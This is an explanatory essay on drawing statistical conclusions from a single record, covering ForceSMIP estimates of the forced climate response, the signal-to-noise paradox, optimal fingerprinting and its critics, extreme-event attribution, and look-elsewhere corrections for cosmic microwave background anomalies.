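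Wills, Deser and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Component Estimation Statistical Method Intercomparison Project (ForceSMIP)*, tested how well researchers can estimate the forced response from a single record. They gave participating teams large ensembles from five climate models to develop and train their methods on. The teams then applied the methods to ten unlabelled records of the years 1950 to 2022, each covering eight variables such as temperature, rainfall and air pressure. Nine of the records were single members from different models' ensembles, and the tenth was reconstructed from observations of the real climate. Only two of the organisers knew which record was which.

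For the nine simulated records, the organisers could check the answers against the average of the whole ensemble. They relied mainly on the five records from models that the teams had not seen in training. The ensemble averages still contained a little internal variability, which made the error scores uncertain by about 8%.

The project compared 30 methods, including three simple ones for reference. Seventeen did not use geographical patterns from the training models. Some assumed that forced changes are slower than most internal variability, and kept only the patterns that vary mainly over ten years or more. Others assumed that the forced response everywhere follows the global average temperature. The remaining 13 methods learned the geographical patterns of the forced response from the training models, in some cases with neural networks.

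The main score was the typical error in a method's map of trends, as a percentage of the typical size of the true forced trends. For surface temperature from 1980 to 2022, the errors were between 30% and 60%. Most methods did better than treating the whole observed trend as forced. The errors were larger for rainfall and air pressure, but so was the improvement over the raw trends, because these variables have more internal variability.

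This score can favour methods that underestimate the forced response. Suppose the forced trends have a typical size of 1 and the internal ones a typical size of 2. Using the raw trends as the estimate gives an error of 200%, and estimating zero everywhere gives 100%. Multiplying the raw trends by 0.2 gives 89%. The same kind of shrinkage improves noisy estimates for individual patients. Some of the machine learning methods did estimate almost no forced change in rainfall and pressure. Wills and colleagues therefore also measured the correlation between the estimated and true maps, since shrinking all of a map's values by the same factor does not change its pattern. No method was best on every variable and measure.

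### Similar scores, different answers

The teams' methods that had done well in the tests often disagreed when applied to the real record. The table shows the forced part of several changes. The first three rows give the middle two thirds of the estimates.

| Change in the real climate | Estimates of the forced part |
|---|---|
| Global average warming, 1950–2022 | 0.89 to 1.07°C |
| Warming of the hottest day of the year in continental Europe | 1.9 to 2.8 times the global average |
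| Warming of the central equatorial Pacific relative to the ocean as a whole, 1950–2022 | −0.27 to 0.10°C |
| Slow swings in North Atlantic temperature | Almost none of the change to almost all of it |

The methods agree closely about global warming, but not about whether external causes warmed the equatorial Pacific more or less than other oceans. Earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about the North Atlantic, and ForceSMIP suggests that their different methods could explain why. The two methods that attributed the largest and smallest shares to external causes differed only in whether they kept one slow pattern or two.

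The simpler methods tend to give answers close to the observed trends, while those trained on models tend to match the models. For example, the eastern Pacific cooled from 1980 to 2022, although in models, external causes warm it. In the estimate from one of the simpler methods, almost all of the observed pattern was forced. One of the trained methods gave a forced pattern much closer to the models', so internal variability would explain most of the difference between the models and the observations. Both methods had performed well in the tests, the second slightly better, but Wills and colleagues say they cannot tell which is closer to the truth.

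A method's score on simulated records predicts its error on the real record well only if the Earth is exchangeable with the models. Testing on five unseen models gives only five cases for judging how much the method's performance varies between climates. If every model has the same mistaken forced response, a method that has learned the mistake will score well on all five.

### Checking the models' variability

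Even the comparison with a single ensemble assumes that the model's internal variability is realistic. Deser and colleagues acknowledge that their model's variability was about 15–25% too large in parts of North America. Too much variability makes the ensemble too wide, so a real discrepancy may be mistaken for chance, while too little can cause the opposite error.

*Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Climate Models* (Gruber, Funk and colleagues, 2026) isolates a model's internal variability by subtracting one ensemble member from another. Both members contain the same forced response and systematic errors, so these cancel. If the internal parts are independent and each has variance σ², the average squared difference is 2σ². The paper applies this method to a 50-member ensemble to study the balance between rainfall and evaporation in Spain and Portugal. The model reproduced the main patterns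 of variability in a reconstruction of the real climate from 1991 to 2020.

Slow fluctuations are much harder to check. A 140-year record has 140 annual values, and if they are independent, we can estimate their standard deviation to within about 12%. But the record has only seven 20-year periods, so a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of their averages runs from about 0.6 to 2.2 times the observed value. Researchers also have to remove the forced response, which is what they are trying to find, before they can measure the variability.

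### The signal-to-noise paradox

Seasonal forecasts provide another check, because forecasters can compare their ensembles with a new outcome every year. One of the things they predict is the North Atlantic Oscillation, a seesaw in air pressure between Iceland and the Azores that affects whether northern Europe has a mild, stormy winter or a cold, calm one. The average of the forecasts sometimes predicts the real winters better than it predicts the individual members of its own ensemble. Climate scientists call this the signal-to-noise paradox, and measure it with the ratio of predictable components:

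RPC = (correlation of the average with reality) / (correlation of the average with a member).

*A Bayesian framework for verification and recalibration of ensemble forecasts* (2015) analysed winter forecasts with 24 members. It found that the predictable signal was 1.73 times as large as the unpredictable noise in the real world but only 0.21 times as large in the model. If the real and simulated winters contain the same signal apart from its strength, these figures imply that the average forecast has a correlation of 0.62 with the real winters and 0.15 with a further member. The ratio of the two correlations is therefore about 4, whereas it would be about 1 if the real winters behaved like another member.

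When a model's signal is too weak, researchers who treat its ensemble members as realistic alternatives to the real record will attribute too much to chance. Clement, Cane and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal-to-Noise Problem in Model Simulation of Decadal Climate Modes*, argue that this has happened with slow changes in the Atlantic and Pacific. In simulations from more than 50 models, the forced response followed the observed fluctuations of recent decades but was too small. Internal variability hid it in any single run, so the changes appeared unpredictable. Doug Smith of the UK's Met Office gives a ratio of 11 for one set of North Atlantic forecasts, and estimates that extracting such a weak signal takes 100 times as many members. This agrees with the formula, in which *N* rises a hundredfold when *F* is ten times smaller.

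The evidence for the paradox is limited because it too comes from a single history. With 20 winters, a correlation of 0.62 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24 to 0.83. *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Forecasts* (Weisheimer, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few unusual winters account for most of the effect, and that it appears in the late twentieth century but not in earlier decades. *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts* (Roberts, 2024) reports a ratio of about 1.5 for forecasts of days 16 to 45 in the winters of 2001–2020. The result did not hold with smaller ensembles and forecasts from 1959 to 2023.

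Weisheimer and colleagues consider the paradox unsolved after a decade of debate. Possible causes include models that are too coarse and weak simulated links between the tropics and the North Atlantic. The methods in ForceSMIP gave such different estimates of the real forced response in air pressure that the paradox's size in long-term trends should also be treated with caution.

### Estimating the forced response without an ensemble

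Mankovich and colleagues propose a method that needs no ensemble for training. They assume that each state of the climate depends on the previous state, the current external forcing and random noise:

x(t) = A x(t−1) + B y(t) + ξ(t).

Here *x* describes the temperature or pressure map, *y* is the forcing and ξ is the noise. The matrix *A* determines how disturbances spread and fade, and *B* determines how the climate responds to forcing. The researchers estimate both from the single record by least squares. They then run the equation without the noise, starting a century before the period of interest so that the choice of starting state no longer matters. This gives the forced response:

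F(t) = B y(t) + A B y(t−1) + A² B y(t−2) + …

Internal variability is what remains in the record after the forced warming is subtracted. Suppose a region retains 80% of its temperature anomaly from one year to the next and gains 0.1°C a year for each unit of forcing. If the forcing rises from 0 to 1 and stays there, the forced warming is 0.1°C in the first year, 0.18°C in the second and 0.244°C in the third, and eventually approaches 0.5°C. If the observed warming in the third year is 0.4°C, the other 0.156°C is internal variability.

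The method combines two older approaches. Setting *B* to zero gives a model that ignores the forcing, and setting *A* to zero gives an ordinary regression on the forcing without memory. In tests on ensembles from four climate models, the method matched or outperformed established alternatives.

The estimate depends on three assumptions: that the climate's dynamics are linear, that its response to forcing is linear, and that the effects of the starting conditions have died away. It also depends on correct forcing data. The basic version uses one global figure for each year, so it could mistake a regional response to local air pollution for internal variability. Conversely, if a slow natural fluctuation happened to rise over the same decades as greenhouse gases, least squares would count some of it as forced. The estimate does not require a climate model, but the researchers used climate models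 to test its accuracy.

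## Attributing climate trends and single weather events to causes

Greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions, changes in the sun and aerosols (fine particles in polluted air) have all acted on the climate at the same time, so separating the forced response from internal variability does not show which of them produced it. Climate scientists therefore distinguish detection, which means showing that a change is too large to be internal variability alone, from attribution, which means working out how much each external cause contributed to it.

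### Optimal fingerprinting

The standard method, which Klaus Hasselmann introduced in 1979, relies on different causes having different patterns of effects. More greenhouse gas warms the lower atmosphere and cools the stratosphere, for example, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Researchers run climate models with one cause at a time and average the runs to get a pattern of expected change, or fingerprint, for each cause. They then look for the combination of fingerprints that best matches the observations:

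y = Xβ + ε.

Here *y* lists the observed changes in different places and periods, each column of *X* is one fingerprint, and ε is internal variability. The scaling factors in β measure how strongly each fingerprint appears in the observations. A factor of 1 means the real response is as large as the simulated one, and a factor of 0 means the pattern is absent.

Researchers estimate β by generalized least squares, as biologists do for related species. Here the covariance matrix, Σ, describes internal variability instead of shared ancestry. Suppose models predict that greenhouse gases will warm two regions by 1°C each. The first warms by 0.9°C, and its internal variability has a standard deviation of 0.2°C. The second warms by 2°C, with a standard deviation of 1°C. If the two regions vary independently, an unweighted fit gives a scaling factor of 1.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45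 to 2.45. Generalized least squares gives the steadier region 25 times as much weight, so the estimate falls to 0.94 and the interval narrows to 0.56 to 1.33.

According to *Adaptable Fingerprinting with Nonlinear Shrinkage for Climate Change Detection and Attribution* (2026), a scaling factor significantly different from 0 indicates detection, and an interval that includes 1 supports attribution. The two-region example meets both conditions. The second condition is weak on its own, because an interval from 0.1 to 5 also includes 1. The method assumes that the effects of different causes can be added together. *Theoretical tools for understanding the climate crisis from Hasselmann's program and beyond* (2023) warns that leaving out a cause can lead researchers to attribute its effects to another.

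*Improved optimal fingerprinting based on estimating equations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied a recent version of the method to temperatures from 1951 to 2020. The interval for human influence on global temperature was above 0 and included 1, while natural causes had no detectable effect. The paper estimated that human activity had warmed the world by 1.01 to 1.25°C between 1850–1900 and 2010–20, compared with observed warming of 1.21°C. A separate fit attributed 1.70 to 2.11°C of warming to greenhouse gases and 0.42 to 0.89°C of cooling to aerosols. The total is more certain than either part, because a little more greenhouse warming with a little more aerosol cooling would fit the record almost as well.

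### Checking the noise

Researchers estimate the covariance matrix Σ from control runs, long simulations in which the external causes do not change. Li and colleagues cut 29 control runs into 181 stretches of 70 years. But their global record contains 696 numbers, so the full matrix has more than 240,000 distinct entries, far too many to estimate reliably from 181 examples. Li and colleagues call the label "optimal" a misnomer because generalized least squares is optimal only when Σ is known. An older version of the method gave narrower intervals on the same data and even seemed to detect an effect of natural causes. *Fingerprint Analysis for Climate Change Detection and Attribution* (2026) estimates the covariance in another way and reaches different conclusions about several regions.

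Allen and Tett (1999), in *Checking for model consistency in optimal fingerprinting*, proposed a test of whether the simulated noise is realistic. The residuals, which are the differences between the observations and the fit, should resemble the models' internal variability. If so, the quantity

ε̂ᵀΣ⁻¹ε̂

should be close to the number of observations minus the number of fingerprints. In the two-region example it should be about 1, and a value above 3.8 would fail the test at the 5% level. The actual value is 1.2. If the models had wrongly given the second region a variability of only 0.2°C, the value would have been about 15.

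A model can still pass the test if it has too much variability or if its slow fluctuations are wrong. Sippel and colleagues (2021) note that confidence in detection depends heavily on the model chosen. In some high-variability models, the observed warming is only about twice the standard deviation of internal trends. It would then be highly unlikely, but not impossible, that internal variability explains much of the warming.

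### McKitrick's critique and the replies

In August 2021 the economist Ross McKitrick published a critique of Allen and Tett's article and summarised it in *The IPCC's attribution methodology is fundamentally flawed* (2021). Allen and Tett relied on the Gauss–Markov theorem, which gives the conditions under which a least-squares estimate is unbiased and as precise as possible. McKitrick argued that they had left out one of these conditions, which is that the noise must be unrelated to the fingerprints. If a missing cause has a pattern similar to that of greenhouse gases, this condition fails and the estimate is biased. He also objected that nobody had properly defined what the residual test checks, and that the noise estimate comes from models in which greenhouse gases are already assumed to have a large effect.

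In *Climate attribution method overstates "fingerprints" of external forcing* (2023), McKitrick mentions a partial reply by the statistician Hanyue Chen and colleagues. They concluded that the method withstands much of the criticism if the control runs are independent of the observations and give a good estimate of the real noise. If the estimate is poor, the scaling factors are less precise but remain unbiased under routine conditions. They also considered the residual test valid for comparing simulated and real variability. Allen replied briefly outside the journals. According to McKitrick, by December 2023 neither Allen nor Tett had submitted a reply to the journal that published the critique.

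Cummins, Stephenson and Stott (2022) examined a related danger in *Could detection and attribution of climate change trends be spurious regression?*, submitted before McKitrick's article appeared. In an ordinary regression, two unrelated quantities can seem strongly connected because both drift over time. If the fingerprints really explain the warming, the residuals should fluctuate around a steady level instead of drifting. The paper showed that this follows from the method's standard assumptions, and found no evidence against those assumptions in global temperature and simulations from 13 models. It concluded that the attribution of global warming is very likely not spurious.

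McKitrick's 2023 article raised another problem. A fingerprint is an average of a limited number of runs, so it still contains noise, which makes ordinary least squares underestimate the scaling factor. If the noise has a tenth of the true fingerprint's variance, the estimate from a single fingerprint is about 9% too low. Many researchers correct for this with total least squares, which requires them to know the size of the noise in the fingerprints relative to the noise in the observations. In McKitrick's simulations, this method often overcorrected when the human and natural fingerprints were negatively correlated, as they were in the models he examined. It could even give a positive estimate when the true effect was zero.

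Referees at two climate journals rejected the article, arguing that the ratio is known from the number of runs in the average. McKitrick replied that this assumes the models' variability is the same size as the real climate's. Li and colleagues cite tests that reject this assumption in many regions, so his objection has merit. But their own method, which allows modelled and real variability to differ and does not use total least squares, still detects human influence on global temperature. The criticism therefore matters more for the width of the intervals and for particular regions than for the main conclusion.

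### Probability ratios for single events

Fingerprinting suits trends over decades. A single flood or heatwave is a different problem, because extreme weather happens in any climate. Let p₁ be the yearly probability of an event at least as extreme as the observed one in today's climate, and p₀ the probability in a climate without human influence. Researchers combine them in two ways:

probability ratio = p₁/p₀

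fraction of attributable risk = 1 − p₀/p₁.

Suppose a flood of a certain size has a 1/50 chance of occurring in any year now and would have had a 1/500 chance without warming. The probability ratio is then 10, and the fraction of attributable risk is 0.9. In 500 years of today's climate we would expect ten such floods, nine more than in the same period without warming.

Researchers can estimate the two probabilities by counting floods in ensembles of simulations with and without human influence, but rare events need very large ensembles. With 1,000 simulated years of each climate, they might count about 20 floods with human influence and 2 without. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 2 to 43. They can get a more precise estimate from the same simulations by fitting a curve designed for extremes, as long as the curve has the right shape.

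### Whether warming caused this flood

In 2016 Alexis Hannart, Judea Pearl and colleagues distinguished between necessary and sufficient causes of weather events. Warming was a necessary cause of the flood if the flood would not have happened without it. Warming is a sufficient cause if it would produce a flood in a year that would otherwise have had none. Saying that there is a 90% chance that warming caused the flood is too simple because it doesn't specify which kind of cause is meant. The table gives the probabilities, assuming for the moment that warming never prevents a flood.

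| Type of cause | Formula | One year | A century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | 1 − p₀/p₁ | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Sufficient | (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀) | 0.018 | 0.84 |
| Necessary and sufficient | p₁ − p₀ | 0.018 | 0.69 |

In the last column, the event is at least one flood in a hundred years. Warming is very far from sufficient for a flood in a given year, but close to sufficient for at least one in a century. The 0.9 probability that warming was necessary applies only to a flood in one particular year.

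Even this requires assuming that warming never prevents a flood. Without that assumption, the probability can be anywhere from 0.9 to 1, just as the probability that aspirin cured Ann could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. The assumption is unrealistic, because a century of different emissions would have changed the weather on every day. If floods in the two climates happen in unrelated years, the probability that this year's flood would not have happened without warming is 1 − 1/500, or 0.998.

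But the same argument would make almost anything a necessary cause. A butterfly that altered the weather without affecting the climate would score 1 − 1/50, or 0.98, although it made floods no more likely in general. The probability ratio is more useful because it distinguishes the two causes, at 10 for warming and 1 for the butterfly. However, it describes a type of event in a climate and cannot show what would have happened on one date.

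### The Russian heatwave of 2010

In 2010 western Russia had by far its hottest July on record. Randall Dole and colleagues concluded in 2011 that the heatwave was mainly natural, caused by a high-pressure system that stayed in place for weeks. Later that year, Stefan Rahmstorf and Dim Coumou estimated an 80% probability that Moscow's July record would not have occurred without recent warming, and said this contradicted Dole's result.

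Friederike Otto and colleagues showed in 2012 that the two findings were compatible. Dole's team had asked how much of the extra heat was due to warming, while Rahmstorf and Coumou had asked how much warming raised the chance of a record. In simulations, Otto's team found that most of the heatwave's magnitude came from internal variability, but that a heatwave of this size had become about three times as likely since the 1960s.

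An example shows how both can be true. Suppose July temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2°C, warming has raised the average by 1°C, and one July is 5°C hotter than the old average. Warming accounts for one of the five degrees, or 20%, and natural variability accounts for the other four. Warming has also raised the probability of a July at least this hot from 1/161 to 1/44, a probability ratio of 3.7. The fraction of attributable risk is therefore 0.73, which means that warming accounts for 73% of the present risk of such a July.

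### The storyline approach

In a probability study the weather varies, much as chance varies in a rerun of Ann's headache. The storyline approach holds the weather pattern fixed and estimates how warming changed its effects, which is closer to a counterfactual. Wen Lele (2026), in China Science Daily, describes one such method, in which researchers enter data on the event into a weather model and remove the influence of greenhouse gases. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming. If rainfall changes in proportion to moisture, the same storm in a world 1.3°C cooler would have dropped about 8% less rain.

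If the event can happen only under a certain weather pattern, the probability ratio is the product of two others:

p₁/p₀ = (change in the pattern's probability) × (change in the event's probability given the pattern).

A storyline study examines only how warming affects an event when a given weather pattern occurs, not how often the pattern occurs. Suppose warming makes a flood three times as likely whenever the pattern occurs. If the pattern has become half as common, the flood is still 1.5 times as likely overall. If the pattern is now only a quarter as common, the flood has become less likely.

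Supporters argue that scientists understand the second factor much better than the first. The dispute over the September 2013 floods in Colorado is an example. Martin Hoerling and colleagues used a climate model and concluded that climate change had probably made such heavy rain less likely there. Kevin Trenberth, John Fasullo and Theodore Shepherd objected in 2015 that a global model could not be trusted to simulate such an unusual storm. They pointed to the exceptionally warm sea off Mexico, which had supplied much of the moisture. They also argued that a study that fails to find a change in probability can give the false impression that warming had no effect.

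Critics reply that ignoring the first factor can make warming seem more harmful than it is, since warmer air nearly always holds more moisture. A planner deciding how high to build a flood wall also needs to know how often floods will come. Ignoring the first factor can also make warming seem less harmful than it is. Mann (2026), in *Comments on National Academy of Sciences Report on Climate Change*, cites research by his own group finding that a jet-stream pattern that causes persistent summer heat and rain became three times as common in 50 years. If warming is responsible, taking this pattern as given would leave out an important part of warming's effect.

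The two approaches answer different questions, so a study of one event can reasonably use both. A storyline can show that warming made a particular storm wetter, even when researchers cannot tell whether such storms have become more common.

### The National Academies' 2026 assessment

The US National Academies' July 2026 report, *Attribution of Extreme Weather and Climate Events and Their Impacts*, reviewed the field. A chart described in VX News' *VX Excerpt* ranks types of event by the committee's confidence in attributing specific cases. Extreme heat comes first, followed by extreme cold and large-scale heavy rain. Droughts, tropical cyclones and wildfires are in the middle, followed by storms outside the tropics, snow and ice. Severe thunderstorms, and the tornadoes and hail they bring, are at the bottom.

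Confidence in attributing an event is high when it depends directly on air temperature and covers an area large enough for models to simulate. Claims Journal's *Scientists Affirm Climate Change Fuels Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that tornadoes and hail are too small for models to represent reliably. Many regions, especially in the Global South, also lack long weather records. According to a summary by Curry (2016), there was little or no confidence in attributing severe thunderstorms in the Academies' previous report, published in 2016, and confidence is still lowest for these storms after a decade of progress.

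News reports on the assessment give different levels of confidence for hurricanes and fires, but both can be right because they describe different things. Eos reports low confidence in attributing specific hurricanes and fires, while Inside Climate News' *As Climate Extremes Collide, Attribution Science Evolves* reports that the committee's chair, James Hurrell, listed tropical storm intensity and dangerous fire weather among the areas of high confidence. Warming makes hot, dry conditions more common, but a particular fire also depends on how it started and how people had managed the land.

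In *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), the Academies call for common standards, more detailed global models and more studies that apply several methods to the same event. They also recommend regular peer review for the groups that publish results within days of a disaster. Claims about deaths and financial losses need more caution because these depend on buildings, health care and where people live as well as on the weather, so doubling the likelihood of a flood does not necessarily double the expected damage.

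Mann thinks the report is too cautious, particularly where it states that the jet-stream changes "have not yet been definitively linked" to human-caused warming. Roger Pielke Jr. of the American Enterprise Institute objected to the project's purpose before it had any findings, calling it "stealth advocacy" for climate lawsuits on the day the committee first met.

### Defining an event after it has happened

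Researchers usually choose an event after it has happened, and they must also decide how to define it. A heatwave could be the hottest afternoon in one city or the hottest week across three countries. Choosing the area and period that make the event look most extreme is a form of searching many statistics for a striking one, and it makes the event seem rarer than it was. This choice can also inflate the probability ratio. In the July example, the ratio is 3.7 for a month 5°C above the old average and 5.8 for a month 7°C above it.

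The choice of area affects the probability ratio even when nobody is looking for a dramatic result. Average temperatures vary less over a larger area, so the same warming stands out more. If a larger area had a standard deviation of 1°C instead of 2°C, a July with a present probability of 1/44 would have a ratio of 17 instead of 3.7. Two studies of the same heatwave can therefore report very different ratios if they use different areas.

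It is also hard to decide whether to include the event itself when estimating how often such events happen. Including it tends to make them seem too common, because the study would not exist if the event had not occurred, while leaving it out tends to make them seem too rare. When World Weather Attribution, a group that carries out rapid studies, fitted a curve to the years before the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, the 2021 temperatures were above the curve's maximum. Wen reports that in a later comparison, this heatwave was a once-in-1,000-years event under some methods and about a once-in-50-years event under others.

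The choice of which events to study can also bias conclusions about how warming has affected extreme weather as a whole. Suppose heatwaves and cold spells used to be equally common, and warming has doubled the number of heatwaves and halved the number of cold spells. A team that studies every heatwave and cold spell as it happens will study four heatwaves for each cold spell, so 80% of its studies will find that warming made the event more likely. Each study may be correct, but the 80% would be a poor guide to the overall effect of warming.

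Researchers can reduce these problems by fixing the regions, durations and thresholds in advance. This is already practical for daily temperatures. Climate Central, a research nonprofit, publishes automated maps of how much more or less common warming has made the current temperatures, so it does not have to choose an event's boundaries after a disaster. Floods and storms are harder to define in advance, because the area that matters depends on where the rain falls and which rivers it reaches.

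## Unusual features found after looking at the only sky

Cosmologists who notice something odd in the largest patterns on the sky have no second sky to check it against. They have already measured those patterns almost as precisely as anyone can, and they devised most of their tests for oddities after seeing the maps. Climate scientists, by contrast, can fix a definition today and apply it to next year's weather.

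### The cosmic microwave background

The cosmic microwave background is radiation left over from about 370,000 years after the Big Bang, when the universe had cooled enough for light to travel freely. It reaches us from every direction at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and its temperature varies across the sky by roughly one part in 100,000. The satellites COBE, WMAP and Planck have mapped these variations in increasing detail.

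The standard model of cosmology treats the variations as random, so it predicts how strong variations of each size should be on average, but not where the hot and cold patches will be. It also assumes statistical isotropy, meaning that these averages are the same in every direction.

To compare a map with the model, cosmologists break it down into standard patterns, much as a sound engineer breaks down a chord into notes. Each pattern has an order ℓ, and its patches are about 180°/ℓ across. The pattern at ℓ = 1, the dipole, comes mostly from our own motion. The next two are the quadrupole (ℓ = 2) and the octopole (ℓ = 3). There are 2ℓ + 1 separate patterns of order ℓ, each with an amplitude *a*, and the power at that order is the average of their squares:

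C_ℓ = Σa²/(2ℓ + 1).

A graph of this power against ℓ is called the power spectrum. The standard model fits it extremely well with about six adjustable numbers.

### Cosmic variance

The model predicts the average power over all the skies that the same process could have produced, but we see only one of them. Suppose each amplitude is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean zero and variance *C*. Its square then has mean *C* and variance 2C². Averaging 2ℓ + 1 squares reduces the variance to 2C²/(2ℓ + 1), so the relative error is

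ΔC/C = √(2/(2ℓ + 1)).

Cosmic variance, the uncertainty that comes from having only one sky to observe, is 63% for the quadrupole, which has only five amplitudes, and 3% at ℓ = 1,000, which has 2,001. A better telescope cannot reduce it, because even a perfect map contains only five quadrupole amplitudes.

Knight and Knox (2017), in *The low level of correlation observed in the CMB sky*, found that the measured quadrupole had less than a sixth of the predicted average power. In their simulations, 3.9% of skies had a quadrupole at least as weak, so the result is less serious for the model than the size of the shortfall suggests.

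### The main anomalies

Researchers have found several large-scale features that rarely appear in simulated skies. Temperatures at points more than 60° apart are almost uncorrelated. The quadrupole and octopole lie in nearly the same plane, although their orientations should be unrelated. Temperature variations are stronger in one half of the sky than in the other, and odd values of ℓ have more power than even ones.

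The Milky Way glows at the same wavelengths as the cosmic microwave background, so researchers usually mask the worst-affected part of the sky. Herold, Addison and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Full-Sky Low-Multipole Cosmic Microwave Background Temperature Anisotropy*, removed the glow well enough to mask only 1% of the sky instead of 26%. The table shows how often simulated skies were at least as unusual as ours.

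| Feature | 26% of the sky hidden | 1% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Little correlation beyond 60° | 0.2% | 6–7% |
| Quadrupole and octopole aligned | Hard to interpret | 0.06–0.13% |
| Weak variations in the northern half of the sky | 0.14–0.17% | 0.34–0.40% |
| Uneven strength of local variations | 0.13–0.16% | 2.2–2.8% |
| More power at odd ℓ than at even ℓ | 5–6% | About 3% |

The test of northern variations uses a coarser map, on which the two masks hide 46% and 4% of the sky. Physicists often express such probabilities in sigmas, where 2σ corresponds to 4.6%, 3σ to 0.27% and 5σ to about 1 in 1.7 million. Two of the anomalies therefore fell from about 3σ to about 2σ when more of the sky became visible.

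The Cold Spot is an unusually cold region about 10° across, with a significance of roughly 3σ. *The CMB Cold Spot under the lens II* (2025) mentions recent evidence that nearby galaxies in the same direction could cause much of it.

WMAP and Planck both detected these features with different instruments, so faulty equipment is an unlikely explanation. But both satellites observed the same sky, so counting their maps as two samples of what the early universe could have produced would be pseudoreplication.

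### The look-elsewhere effect

If researchers carry out *N* independent tests, and each has a probability *p* of giving a striking result by chance, the probability of at least one such result is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Twenty independent tests at a threshold of p = 0.01 have an 18% chance of producing at least one false positive. This rise in the chance of a false positive as more tests are run is called the look-elsewhere effect. A hundred tests have a 24% chance of producing at least one at 3σ, but 100,000 tests have only about a 6% chance of producing one at 5σ.

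The correction is simple when the number of tests is known. *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded* (2026) compared 248 combinations of models and data and set its threshold at 2.88σ, where one false alarm is expected across all the tests. That standard is lenient, because even independent tests would have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

Nobody has such a list for the microwave background. In *Large-Angle Anomalies in the Microwave Background*, Bunn (2010) shows how easily a striking feature can turn up in a random map. In one simulated sky, the two hottest spots were almost exactly opposite each other, which has a probability of less than 1%. Someone who noticed this could easily start looking for a physical explanation, although the map was randomly generated.

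Scott (2018), in *The Standard Model of Cosmology*, applies the same reasoning to the Cold Spot. The chance of a cold region of this size in this exact direction is tiny, but it could have appeared anywhere, and allowing for that raises the probability to about 0.1%. The probability rises further because researchers also chose the size and shape of the filter that makes the spot stand out, and because a hot spot or a triangle of spots would have been just as interesting.

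Scott compares such features to the digits of π, which contain six 9s in a row starting at the 762nd decimal place. If the digits are random, the probability of six 9s in a row by then is about 0.08%. A run of any other digit would have been nearly as striking, and including those raises the probability to just under 1%. Including shorter runs at earlier positions raises it to about 10%, and we could have noticed other patterns, such as 123456.

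### One anomaly with two corrections

Knight and Knox examined the lack of correlation beyond 60° in detail. The usual way to measure it is

S = ∫ C(θ)² d(cos θ), from cos θ = −1 to cos θ = ½,

where C(θ) is the correlation between points separated by an angle θ. The upper limit corresponds to 60°. Only 0.7% of their simulated skies had a lower value of *S* than ours.

They first asked how much of this was due to the weak quadrupole. When they kept only simulated skies with a similarly weak one, the proportion rose to 8%. The two features are therefore largely the same oddity, and a researcher who treats them as separate evidence is counting it twice. The result does not explain why the quadrupole is weak.

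The second correction accounted for choosing the statistic after seeing the data. Knight and Knox let the upper limit vary and found that our sky looked most unusual with a limit of about 68°, where the p-value was 0.36%. They then chose, for each simulated sky, the limit that made it look most unusual. About 2.9% of the simulated skies looked at least as unusual as ours. This is about eight times the original p-value, so trying every possible limit was equivalent to about eight independent tests. The number is small because neighbouring limits give nearly the same answer.

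| Correction | p-value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.007 |
| Weak quadrupole | 0.08 |
| Choice of angle | 0.03 |
| Both | 0.22 |

Knight and Knox consider 0.03 too low because the angle was only one of many choices. Researchers also chose to look at correlations, to square them and to concentrate on large separations. A full correction would also require simulating which statistic the researchers would have invented if the sky had looked different.

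### Four anomalies at once

In *Strong Evidence Against a Statistically Isotropic Universe* (2026, revised from a version first posted in 2023), Jones, Copi and colleagues argue that the anomalies should not be dismissed one at a time. They took four: the low correlation, the alignment, the weak northern variations and the excess of power at odd ℓ. If these tended to occur together in the standard model, having all four would be little more surprising than having one. They therefore simulated 100 million skies and counted those at least as unusual as ours in all four ways.

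They did this for four versions of the Planck map, each cleaned by a different method. The counts were 0, 1, 3 and 18. Low correlation and weak northern variations occurred together about 30 times as often as they would if unrelated, but the other pairs were nearly independent. Jones and colleagues conclude that the universe is probably not statistically isotropic.

However, a probability of 3 in 100 million overstates the evidence even before any correction for choosing the tests, because it counts only skies at least as unusual as ours on every test. A sky that was slightly less unusual on one test and far more unusual on another would have been just as impressive. Suppose two independent tests each give p = 0.05. The chance that both p-values are 0.05 or less is 0.0025, but the chance that their product is 0.0025 or less is 0.017. With four independent tests, the chance that the product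 is 3 in 100 million or less is about 3 in 100,000.

The choice of tests matters even more. The next table assumes that researchers could choose from a number of independent statistics and reported the four with the lowest p-values. It gives the chance that the product of those four p-values would be 3 × 10⁻⁸ or less in a universe that fits the standard model.

| Statistics available | Chance of so low a product |
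|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 50 | 9% |
| 100 | 34% |

The disagreement is largely about which row applies. Scott favours a very large number. He points out that the microwave background has been measured with a total significance of more than 1,000σ. Because significance adds in squares, this is enough for 1,000²/3², or over 100,000, separate 3σ effects, so a few unexpected ones should not be surprising. But most of that information concerns small scales. The same formula applied to ℓ = 2 to 30, where most of the anomalies are, gives only about 50. Neither figure counts the possible tests, because researchers can combine the same measurements in endless ways.

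Jones and colleagues accept some penalty, but only for tests that researchers considered and that gave normal results. They reject penalties for tests that were never considered, including new ones invented to dilute an awkward result. They also argue that other anomalies they left out should count in their favour. To avoid picking the most favourable statistics, they used the four that an earlier study had chosen to represent different types of anomaly, so the table's assumption is somewhat unfair to them.

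Their objection to unlimited penalties is reasonable, since an endless list of imaginary tests could be used to dismiss any anomaly. But tests that nobody ran can still matter. If the sky had contained a triangle of hot spots, somebody would have devised a statistic for triangles and written the paper about that instead. Using an earlier study's list doesn't solve this problem, because that list was compiled after others had noticed the anomalies. Scott admits that the choice of alternatives is partly subjective, but expects a 5σ anomaly to survive any reasonable choice.

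The results from the nearly full sky also weaken the case. Jones and colleagues used the larger mask for the low correlation and the northern variations. In one of Herold and colleagues' maps, switching to the smaller mask makes the product of the four p-values about 70 times larger, mainly because the correlation becomes less unusual.

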